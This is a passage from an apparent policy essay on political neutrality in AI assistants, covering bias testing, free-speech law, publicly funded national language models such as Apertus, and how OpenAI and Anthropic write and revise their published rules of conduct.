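One company's model was thus grading its rivals. GPT-5 graded the same answers and reached the same verdict on 92 percent of pairs, but the two models may share a bias, so a check by people of different politics would be stronger evidence.

The scores for acknowledging the other side were much lower, at 46 percent of answers for Opus 4.1 and 28 percent for Sonnet 4.5. This may be the more important measure for a duty of balance, because an assistant can serve both sides equally well while each user sees only one. But a student preparing for one side of a debate has a good reason to want only that side, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault.

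*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded each answer individually for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent better than their predecessors. Strongly liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly conservative ones did.

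OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so up to 250,000 answers a day could show such signs. The rate among political messages must be higher than the overall rate, because most messages have nothing to do with politics.

Earlier that year, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had shown more than 10,000 Americans 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when someone asks it a question. Readers' impressions are also imperfect evidence, since an accurate answer can sound partisan if one party disputes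 the facts.

The standard paired test also misses differences in the answers that different users get, such as those Timoneda found on abortion, because its requests come from an anonymous user. A tester could find these differences by sending each pair of requests twice, once after a conversation that reveals liberal views and once after one that reveals conservative views. She would then compare the two essays each user received, and compare the essays that the two users received for the same request.

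### Whether neutrality is possible

All these tests assume that an assistant can be more or less neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that no assistant can be completely neutral. The training text reflects its writers' views, and the people who train a model decide which answers count as good. Users also interpret the same answer differently. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because silence about a proposed reform tends to favour the status quo.

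Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers should still try to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing or setting out several reasonable views. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating every political topic by the same rule. Across the market, several assistants with different outlooks might together be more neutral than any single one. Each approach has drawbacks. For example, refusals withhold information, and a market of partisan assistants lets people hear only what they already believe.

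One could reply that the impossibility of strict neutrality matters little, since Britain's due impartiality rule never required broadcasters to have no point of view. Fisher and colleagues could mostly agree, because due impartiality is a way of approximating neutrality.

A more serious objection is to the aim of balance itself. A developer that wants to treat opposing views evenly must first choose which views to include, and will usually take them from current politics. In Jackson, Mississippi, in 1960, an answer halfway between the main opinions among local white voters would still have favoured segregation. Raz denied that governments should aim at neutrality between ideas of the good life. Supporters of even-handed assistants can answer that a company with a billion users has less right than an elected government to choose a side, but they still have to decide which opinions deserve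 a hearing.

If nobody can be fully neutral, every vendor that promises neutrality in a contract is in breach to some degree, and officials can choose which ones to pursue.

### Free speech and the limits on regulation

In the United States, a law requiring AI assistants to be balanced would probably be unconstitutional. Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's choices about what to display, and in what order, as protected expression, much as *Tornillo* had treated an editor's choices. She wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

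The comparison is inexact because an assistant composes sentences instead of arranging other people's. Its developer decides how it should behave, which looks like an editorial choice, but no person chooses the particular words a user reads. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that left moderation to an AI system would still be making its own expressive choice.

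Some scholars make a similar argument about recommendation algorithms, which they regard as prediction and not expression. Brown (2026) replies in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that an editor who told his staff to print only what readers find engaging would still be making an expressive choice. On that reasoning, training an assistant to please its users could be expressive too.

A developer that claims this protection by calling an assistant's answers its own expression may also take on more liability for them. Brown cites *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court treated the app's recommendations as TikTok's own speech. American law shields platforms from many claims over what others post, but the court held that this shield did not cover the company's own speech.

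The one prominent ruling on a chatbot did not settle whether chatbot output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and killed himself. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

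Conway did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive information, which does not depend on whether a machine or its maker has a right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' rights, not those of the foreign senders. In *Red Lion*, the Court used the audience's interest to justify a duty of balance, but a person who asks an assistant for a one-sided essay can use the same interest to object to such a duty.

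Scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the output is generally protected because of the rights of developers and users. Peter Salib argued a year later that it is not protected speech, since no human communicates through it. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, thinks current doctrine protects it but considers this a failure. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has come to care more about editors' control than about the circulation of information, which leaves legislators unable to deal with concentrated power over communication.

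European law gives governments more discretion. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly permits states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". It does not mention AI assistants, so a government that wanted to license them would have to show that the restriction was necessary in a democratic society.

### What could transfer

Procurement conditions can be lawful in the United States if they cover only what the government is buying. An agency may specify how a tool for its own staff should answer, just as it may specify the contents of a training manual. It has less freedom to dictate what the vendor tells everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the work the government was paying for.

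A general licence conditional on neutrality would be the worst precedent to copy. It would combine the vagueness of the public-interest standard with the threat of closure, and the ABC dispute shows how officials can use that combination without ever finding a breach. Officials regulating an assistant would not have to wait for something like the joke about the president's wife, because they could prompt an objectionable answer themselves.

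In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called the answers deceptive under consumer protection law. Microsoft received a letter even though its assistant had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

The FTC's proposal would give a federal agency a similar opening. EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency would become the judge of which answers are accurate enough, and that the draft's vagueness would invite *jawboning*, informal official pressure on private speakers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but urged it to show restraint about its own powers. The FTC's announcement had singled out Colorado's anti-discrimination law as a way of forcing companies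 to serve "the state's ideological objectives". A company trying to obey that law could therefore be accused of deceiving its customers there.

A duty to take a test and publish the results would carry less risk. An outside body could send the same pairs of prompts to every widely used assistant, vary the apparent politics of the user, and release the answers along with the scores. It would have to write new pairs for each test, because developers could train their models on the old ones. Critics could read the essays and dispute the grading, which they cannot do when a company reports only a percentage. A poor result would embarrass a developer but not lead to a fine, so the developer would have less reason to make its assistant avoid politics. In the United States, even compulsory publication might be challenged as compelled speech, but companies could take part voluntarily.

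Whoever wrote the pairs would still have considerable power. An agency under a president's control could add a pair of prompts asking for one essay arguing that the 2020 election was stolen and another arguing that it was not, then mark down any assistant that wrote the second essay better.

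## Public-service mandates for national language models

A government that dislikes how private assistants answer can also fund its own. A *national language model* is one built with public money to serve a country or a language community. Building one does not restrict private companies' speech, and legislators can attach duties to it much as they do to a public service broadcaster.

### What a mandate would have to settle

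- **Whom the model serves.** It might be for civil servants, for software companies or for everyone who lives in the country, including people who can't vote there.
- **Which languages it must handle, and how well.** "Supporting" a small language can mean recognizing it or drafting a legal letter in it, so the mandate needs a test.
- **Which values guide its answers,** and who interprets them when they conflict.
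- **What it may learn from.** If developers use only texts whose owners have not objected, the model has less to learn from.
- **Who directs the developers,** and who can dismiss them.
- **Who pays, and for how long.** A model falls behind within months, so a single grant buys only a short period of usefulness.

The clause on values in a language model's mandate has to be more exact than the one in a broadcaster's. BBC editors can interpret "impartial news" as they decide what goes into each bulletin. But nobody edits a model's answer before the user reads it, so developers have to turn such phrases into training examples or scoring rules beforehand.

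### Five national projects

The table compares five publicly funded projects. *Parameters* are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough measure of its size.

| Project | Who directs it | Public support | Models | Main stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Researchers at two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Over 10 million hours of processor time, plus university funds | 8 and 70 billion parameters; version 1.5 came out in July 2026 | Openness, many languages, lawful data, a charter of values |
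| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | The research institute TNO, the computing cooperative SURF and the national forensic institute | €13.5 million | In training in 2025 | Lawful data, good Dutch, less dependence on foreign companies |
| ALIA (Spain) | The digital ministry and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spanish and EU recovery funds | Up to 40 billion parameters, published in 2025 | Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician; use in government and industry |
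| SEA-LION (Singapore) | AI Singapore, a national research programme | S$70 million for a wider language-model programme | Several versions, most of them adapted from foreign models | Southeast Asian languages and cultures |
| South Korea's programme | The science ministry, which chooses among company-led teams | About 530 billion won | About 100 to 519 billion parameters in early 2026 | Performance close to the world's best, without foreign models |

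Only the Swiss project appears to have published a list of values that its developers then used in training. GPT-NL's organizers have concentrated on data, and in 2025 they agreed to share income with Dutch news publishers in return for their archives. South Korea's programme is industrial policy, and it leaves each company to decide how its model answers questions on subjects such as marriage. The ministry picked five teams in August 2025, set them a target of 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models, and dropped two the following January.

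A model without a written charter still has values, which come from its training data and its developers' choices, or from the foreign model it was adapted from. In *Living constitutions*, a proposal for a Danish model, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) give this as the main reason to write a charter, even though agreeing on one is difficult. Without one, they argue, a national model may adopt the norms of the large private developers.

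### The Swiss charter and its survey

Apertus, first released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion *tokens*, or fragments of text, in more than 1,000 languages. According to EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, 40 percent of this material was not in English. Training took the equivalent of running 10,000 processors for about six weeks. Anyone can download the model, its training recipe and its data, and adapt them for commercial use.

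The technical report *Apertus* (2025) sets out the Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles and is a little over two pages long. Some articles, such as those on clear answers and preventing harm, would suit almost any assistant. Others reflect Swiss politics more, including one on supporting fair group decisions. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the assistant not encourage unhealthy dependence.

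The researchers wrote the charter before asking residents about it. They recruited 163 people through an online panel and a university laboratory, and about 88 percent passed an attention check. Each respondent read all 11 articles and judged how far chatbots should follow them. Agreement averaged 97.3 percent excluding "neutral" and "unsure" answers, and about 91 percent including them.

The researchers concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey is better evidence that the values are shared than that they are distinctively Swiss, because it did not include people in other countries, who might value clear answers just as much. Respondents ranked the article on verified facts and sound reasoning first by a wide margin. They placed collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognizably Swiss of the 11 articles, among the least important.

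Respondents also approved of an article instructing the assistant to handle conflicts between values openly, but the researchers did not ask them to settle a particular conflict. In 2009, 57.5 percent of Swiss voters approved a ban on new minarets. People who respect both direct democracy and cultural diversity may disagree about how the assistant should discuss that result, because the two principles support different answers.

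The universities have some public trust. EPFL's report on a citizens' assembly about AI includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. In the survey, 57 percent trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities to do so. But trusting researchers to build a model carefully is different from authorizing them to choose its norms. The assembly, in which 40 residents deliberated for four days in November 2025, is closer to a body that could draft a charter. The Swiss team says it plans to open the text to wider participation.

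### From the charter to the model's answers

To train the first version, the researchers used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate questions with a factual answer from questions that depend on values. The prompts it marked as controversial, plus others the researchers added from two existing collections, totaled about 73,000. Qwen's labels matched those of human volunteers 73 percent of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52 percent of the items, so they, like teachers, had trouble agreeing on what counts as controversial.

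The researchers then gave Qwen the charter, had it rate possible answers to these prompts from 1 to 9, and trained Apertus towards the higher-rated answers. They instructed Qwen to give only a number, so it provided no reasons that anyone could dispute. To test the ratings, they had Qwen make good answers progressively worse and checked whether the scores fell. This test can show that Qwen gives worse answers lower scores, but not that it applies "fairness" as a resident of Zurich or Lugano would.

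The Swiss text's 11 short articles leave much to interpretation, and much of that interpretation came from Qwen, a foreign company's model. This does not mean that Apertus has absorbed official Chinese opinions, since Qwen was applying the Swiss text.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a different method for the second version. A newer Qwen model reads each answer alongside the charter and suggests how to improve the answer. The developers then train Apertus to answer as it would if it had been given those suggestions. This was the last stage of training for the smaller model. The developers left it out for the larger one because it had made that model worse at mathematics in early trials. After the release, they traced the problem to an inconsistent software setting.

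The charter still had some influence on the larger model, since an earlier stage of general training had raised its score for following the charter by 21 points. With the software setting corrected, the missing stage would have added only 2.4 percent. But the larger model is the one the public is most likely to talk to. Public AI offers it as a chat service (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

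The developers faced a similar choice about which model should write the suggestions. Apertus followed the charter better when it criticized its own answers than when Qwen criticized them, but its mathematics performance fell by roughly 3 percent, and the developers chose Qwen. Both decisions may have been sensible, and Xu and colleagues reported them openly. But they also show that the mandate lacks a rule on how much adherence to the charter the developers may give up for capability, and someone outside the team to approve that tradeoff.

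Companies that run Apertus can change its values further. LM Studio's *apertus v1.5* reproduces standing instructions for the model to "emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles", and any company can delete that line. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that later training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Unlike the BBC's mandate, which covers the programmes that reach its audience, the Swiss charter covers only the model as released.

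### A BBC model and the case for public AI

In *Broadcasting*, a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Viscount Colville of Culross proposed extending public service broadcasting into AI. He imagined a British language model with "the BBC's public service ethos" and ethically sourced training data. He suggested that the BBC might work with a company such as Anthropic, and that its research could feed into the government's AI programme. He admitted that this might be a fantasy.

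The government's green paper on the BBC's next charter was less specific, suggesting only that the BBC be empowered as a leader in new digital technologies and that research and innovation become a public duty again. *Levelling the playing field*, by the centre-left think tank IPPR, objects that the green paper describes innovation mainly as a way to help the economy and the media industry. IPPR wants the BBC to be able to ask what technologies the public needs.

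A BBC model would start with a famous name, a large archive and a mandate that Parliament has debated. The BBC would have to pay for it, though its licence fee income has fallen sharply over the past decade after inflation. Its editors would be responsible for millions of answers that none of them had read, under a complaints system designed for programmes that everyone can replay. If Anthropic supplied the underlying model, much of the model's behaviour would come from Anthropic's published rules of conduct rather than the BBC's charter.

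The BBC already influences AI assistants as a source of news, though largely on terms set by other companies. The BBC blocks ChatGPT from its content, but IPPR found that ChatGPT still uses secondary sources to answer questions about BBC reporting. IPPR recommends rules requiring technology companies to disclose how they use the BBC's material and to negotiate fair terms. Such rules would cost far less than building a new model and would affect assistants that people already use.

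Supporters of *public AI* want a wider set of public institutions. The Public AI Network's *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (2024) calls for public access, public accountability and lasting public goods. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made a similar case that year. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a white paper in 2025 calling for public investment in computing power, data and open models. Current AI, founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025, aims to mobilize $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to private AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Current AI's first prototype runs on Apertus.

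Joshua Tan, who helps run the Public AI chat service, compares public models to highways, water and electricity. The comparison is a good argument for public funding and universal access, but a model, unlike a utility, also answers questions about how people should behave, such as how to treat one's mother. Its mandate therefore needs to cover price, quality and access, as a utility's does, and also include rules on content and independence like those countries wrote for broadcasters.

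### Whether a little-used model can set a standard

Nearly all British adults use the BBC each month. No comparable figure exists for the Swiss model Apertus, whose team counts downloads. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in the first year, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. Downloads don't show how many people use the model, because a single download may serve a whole canton or never be used. In the survey of French-speaking Switzerland, 70 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT.

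The known uses of Apertus are also unlikely to change many norms. The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with it, and the migration office benefits most. A Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for a service answering residents' questions about the city, told Ibrahim that it had not yet used the model for clients. An engineer at another Swiss company estimated that the first version was two years behind the best American models at release.

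Apertus's developers say they are not trying to compete with those models, but a public model could influence private ones even if few people use it. They left out data from websites that asked not to be used for training, including copies collected before the sites asked. Companies can therefore no longer claim that honoring such requests is impossible, though they can still argue that it is expensive. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose team has built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus, told Ibrahim that giving up some data reduces a model's general capabilities.

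Apertus could also set a standard for inspection. Its makers publish copies of the model from successive stages of training, so a researcher can ask the smaller model about ageing parents before and after the charter stage and compare the answers. Users of a closed assistant can read its published rules but can't run this comparison.

Private companies have little reason to follow either example voluntarily. When commercial television began in Britain, Parliament required the new companies by law to be impartial rather than waiting for them to copy the BBC. A public model would probably influence private companies in the same way, by showing legislators and government buyers what they can reasonably demand.

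### Keeping ministers away from the values

A government that controlled a national model could change the model's answers on a disputed subject overnight. Viewers of Polish public television could at least see the news bulletins change, but someone who asks a model one question a month might not notice a change.

Arm's-length rules on appointments and funding would help national models as they help broadcasters. Media Reform Coalition's *The Alternative Green Paper* (2026) collects proposals for the BBC that would also suit a model. Dan Hind and Tom Mills suggest that a council of 120 people, drawn by lot to represent the population, hold managers to account. VLV suggests that its proposed funding commission also oversee appointments. Publishing the model adds a protection that broadcasting never had, because a new minister cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

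In Beltoft and colleagues' scheme for the charter, citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a joint committee of citizens and developers decides on them. The committee marks each provision as *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined*. It deliberately leaves underdetermined provisions open until somebody uses the model in a particular setting.

Suppose the committee is deciding how a Danish assistant should talk about caring for ageing parents. Most members regard a care home as an ordinary choice, while people from some immigrant communities think that children should look after their parents at home. The provision counts as contested if the disagreement survives an informed discussion, comes from an identifiable group and concerns values rather than facts. The committee then records both positions with equal standing and notes who holds each. It writes both texts itself so that the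 minority's is drafted as well as the majority's. Readers of the record can also see whether the same group keeps ending up in the minority.

Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to test whether hostile participants could take over. Half the seats went to developers and half to citizens drawn by lot. A run passed if at most a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful. When attackers pushed harmful provisions, at least 95 percent of runs passed as long as attackers made up no more than 55 percent of the citizens.

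That result depends on the assumption that every developer is honest. With 55 percent of citizens hostile, a committee chosen by lot has about 14 attackers among its 50 members, and the attackers lose most votes. Without the developers' seats, and with at least three-quarters of citizens hostile, the typical run adopted almost nothing but harmful provisions. The simulation leaves out the more likely threat in a state project, a government that appoints the developers, as Law and Justice appointed the managers of Polish television. It also gives every provision a hidden label of harmful or harmless, but people disagree about which norms are harmful. A more practical problem is that the committee ended with a backlog of 465 items even with no attackers.

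### National values and people outside them

A charter of national values can turn one version of a country's culture into the official one. The Swiss charter mostly avoids this by describing how an assistant should behave and saying little about what the Swiss believe. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals, so it was right to survey residents and not only citizens. As further safeguards, Beltoft and colleagues propose that the charter treat human rights as fixed, so that a majority cannot vote them away, and that it state who wrote it and for whom.

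Recording a minority's view does not guarantee that users will see it. Beltoft and colleagues let developers choose whether an assistant presents both positions, follows the majority's by default or refers the matter to a person. If every developer chose to follow the majority's position, the minority's text would have little effect on what users read. A mandate could require the assistant to present both positions when a user asks directly about a contested provision.

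Public funding is easier to justify for small languages, because few companies would earn much from them. The Swiss team assembled about 47,000 training examples in Romansh, which has tens of thousands of speakers, and covered its regional varieties separately. But a public developer can also shift away from small languages. On a set of 911 very hard translations, the larger Apertus model scored 0.66 percent, down from 1.21 percent for its predecessor, and Xu and colleagues think the newer model has become better suited to English. The difference is only about five translations, so it proves little by itself. Publishing results for each language with every release, and letting its speakers choose some of the tests, would show whether the decline is real.

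### Foreign models and chips

South Korea has been the strictest about dependence on foreign models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, including one led by Naver, the country's largest search company. Naver's model processed images with a component taken from Alibaba's Qwen, which the ministry considered a failure of independence. Singapore has accepted dependence but divided it among several suppliers, building versions of SEA-LION on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba as well as on Apertus. It can drop a supplier that becomes unreliable, but each of those models comes with values that its original developer chose.

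Apertus is independent in that its makers trained it from scratch, but they used American chips, answers written by Meta's and Alibaba's models, and Qwen's judgments. Few countries could avoid foreign chips at a reasonable price, though several could share a public computing centre to reduce the risk of being cut off. Foreign models are easier to replace, and a mandate could at least require developers to list each one and explain what it did. A foreign model's role matters more for influence on norms than its country of origin. Naver borrowed a component that helped a model process images, while the makers of Apertus used a borrowed model to help determine which answers agreed with Swiss values.

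## Setting and contesting an assistant's published rules

Most people get their AI assistant from a private company, which also writes the rules for how it should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules. The public can criticize these *published rules of conduct*, as it can a draft curriculum, but each company decides alone whether to act on the criticism. A complaints body could in principle apply the rules as Ofcom applies its Broadcasting Code, though no such body exists for assistants.

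### How the two companies write their rules

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. In February 2025 it gave up its copyright in the text and began putting successive versions on GitHub (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four more revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and another followed on 29 October.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises the Spec. Any employee can comment on the text or propose a change, and dozens have written parts of it. Staff from several departments then approve the final version. Most changes start with public criticism, a problem found in testing, a new company policy or a new product.

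The Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule, but a user can change a default. Some defaults, such as objectivity, change only if the user explicitly asks, while others, such as tone, can adapt to the conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages the assistant from speaking in ways that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on it. This rule is a judgment about how people should live. Many people would welcome it, but a user who disagrees cannot switch it off.

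Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors and acknowledges outside reviewers. It is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, while OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people. During training, Claude uses the constitution to criticize and revise its own answers. Models may well need to understand the reasons for their rules to exercise good judgment in new situations, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). But a long explanation of reasons is harder to use in a complaint than a list of rules, because a complainant has to show which sentence an answer broke.

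Anthropic used Claude's constitution to train a publicly available model before publishing the text. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, a user, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic confirmed it had used the document in training. Anthropic released the official text in January 2026.

### What public consultation changed

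In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI system should behave. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The organizers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list of principles. An experimental model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

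OpenAI ran a different kind of exercise in 2025, after pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited roughly 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, who did not read the Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI looked for places where the model's rankings differed from the participants'.

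Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

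A researcher and an automated system each turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some in September 2025. One clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants also supported letting the assistant tailor political content more closely to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The company postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

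OpenAI may have been right to reject the participants' view on tailored political content. Participants judged single answers, and a person cannot judge the effect of a million persuasive messages, each written for a different voter, by seeing one of them. But the rejection shows that the exercise was advisory. OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which to act on, and it did not ask participants whether the final amendments reflected what they meant.

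The choice of participants also affects the result. Everyone in OpenAI's exercise had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. A sample that matched the world's population would be fairer in one sense, but large countries would then outvote small ones on matters such as how Danes should treat their parents. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that it might one day offer several. That would respect national differences better, but someone would still have to decide which groups get their own default.

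### One clause and the steps of a curriculum procedure

Timoneda's tests of political answers suggest that a clause in the latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new example in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A user has told ChatGPT that she is a committed Democrat, and later asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits courts' deference to government agencies. A good answer gives the arguments of the decision's supporters and critics, while a bad one silently adopts the Democratic view. The user can still ask for a partisan account, but the model should not infer that she wants one.

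A user could reasonably object that her politics are treated differently from her other priorities. Under the same revision, the model may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as regular working hours, to help her compare job offers, as long as it makes its assumptions visible (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). Someone else might object that the clause is too weak, because anyone who wants one-sided news can have it on request. The phrase "supporters and critics" also suits an American court case better than a dispute among eight parties in a European parliament.

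In an open curriculum procedure, the drafters would hear these objections before anyone adopted the text. The clause went through some of the same steps, but in a different order and with different people in charge.

1. **Commission.** A minister or an elected board announces that it will revise a subject. OpenAI decides for itself when to revise the Spec and what the revision will cover.
2. **Drafting.** Texas publishes the names of its expert advisers and their comments. OpenAI describes its contributors by department.
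3. **Comment.** England's government is taking comments on its draft curriculum before it settles the final text. OpenAI published the finished revision in October and invited comments afterwards, so objections can affect only a later version.
4. **Adoption.** The Texas board votes in public, and the minister in England answers to Parliament. At OpenAI, employees approve the text.
5. **Materials.** Publishers write textbooks to match a curriculum, and OpenAI trains its models to match the Spec. Training can lag behind, and the company usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It told reporters in October that current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.
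6. **Teaching.** Researchers observe lessons to find out what pupils actually hear. OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and outsiders can run their own.

OpenAI's procedure is better than a school board's for correcting mistakes. OpenAI can fix a bad clause within weeks, and the exact changes in wording are visible on GitHub, while a mistake in a curriculum may stand for a decade. The company also explained why it rejected the participants' proposals on political content, whereas the Texas board is not obliged to explain why it rejects its advisers' objections.

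Unlike broadcasting rules and school curricula, an assistant's published rules are not adopted by a body that answers to the people affected. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped, and Mowshowitz reports that the section containing it has not changed. But one of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which might reasonably mean keeping regulators and the public from turning against the company. OpenAI's employees have to weigh this goal against the interests of users and everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the power of ordinary shareholders. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust can elect most of Anthropic's. These arrangements may restrain the pursuit of profit, but a user who dislikes a clause cannot vote for the foundation's directors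 or the trustees.

OpenAI defends part of its approach by arguing that a model that obeyed only the instructions the company thought good for society would make OpenAI a judge of morality. This is a good reason to let users change the defaults. It is less helpful for the defaults themselves, because most people never change them and someone must choose what an assistant does for a user who has expressed no preference.

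### What an adjudicator would need

Suppose the user who called herself a Democrat gets a slanted summary of the court's decision and complains. An adjudicator would first need a record of what produced the answer. A screenshot of the conversation leaves out much of this, including the model version, the company's standing instructions and whatever the assistant had stored about her. The company would have to keep these details for a fixed period, as the BBC must keep its recordings.

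Such records are far more sensitive than a recording of the news, so a regulator should not have a general right to search them. But a complainant can release her own records, and an adjudicator can test the assistant with invented users. These methods protect other users' privacy but miss some faults that appear only after months of real use.

The adjudicator would also need a standard precise enough to apply. OpenAI says a good rule should let two readers agree on whether an answer clearly breaks it, even if some cases require judgment. The Supreme Court example meets this test for an obvious case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult ones. A complainant would also need to know which parts of the Spec OpenAI already promises to follow and which it is still working towards. Otherwise the company could answer almost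 any complaint by pointing out that it never claimed its models were perfect.

Another issue is whether people who don't use an assistant have standing to complain about it. A dairy farmer who thinks assistants are turning his neighbours against beef has no conversation to complain about. An adjudicator could let him submit a set of questions, put them to the assistant, and rule on the answers. His complaint would then be about the assistant's general behaviour, like a viewer's request for a review of a year's coverage.

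The remedy has to reach other users too. An apology or a new answer might satisfy the person who complained, but the same model would keep giving similar answers to everyone else. A useful ruling would require the company to look for the cause, try to fix it, and repeat the test on the new version. Retraining takes time and can cause new faults, so the company would need some freedom in how it fixes the problem.

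### The Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and its other platforms. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members, and it funds the board through a trust that it cannot dissolve at will. The board has often ruled against Meta. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions, nine of which overturned Meta's original decision. With roughly one decision for every 100,000 appeals, the board can do little for most people who appeal. It tries to pick cases that raise a wider problem and adds recommendations on Meta's rules.

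Meta has promised to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's wider recommendations but can reject them. By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's count Meta had at least partly implemented, or reported progress on, about three-quarters of them. Those Meta rejects can be important. In 2023 the board told Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts. The board applies Meta's rules, so it has limited power when Meta rewrites them. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, and three months later the board criticized the haste of the change.

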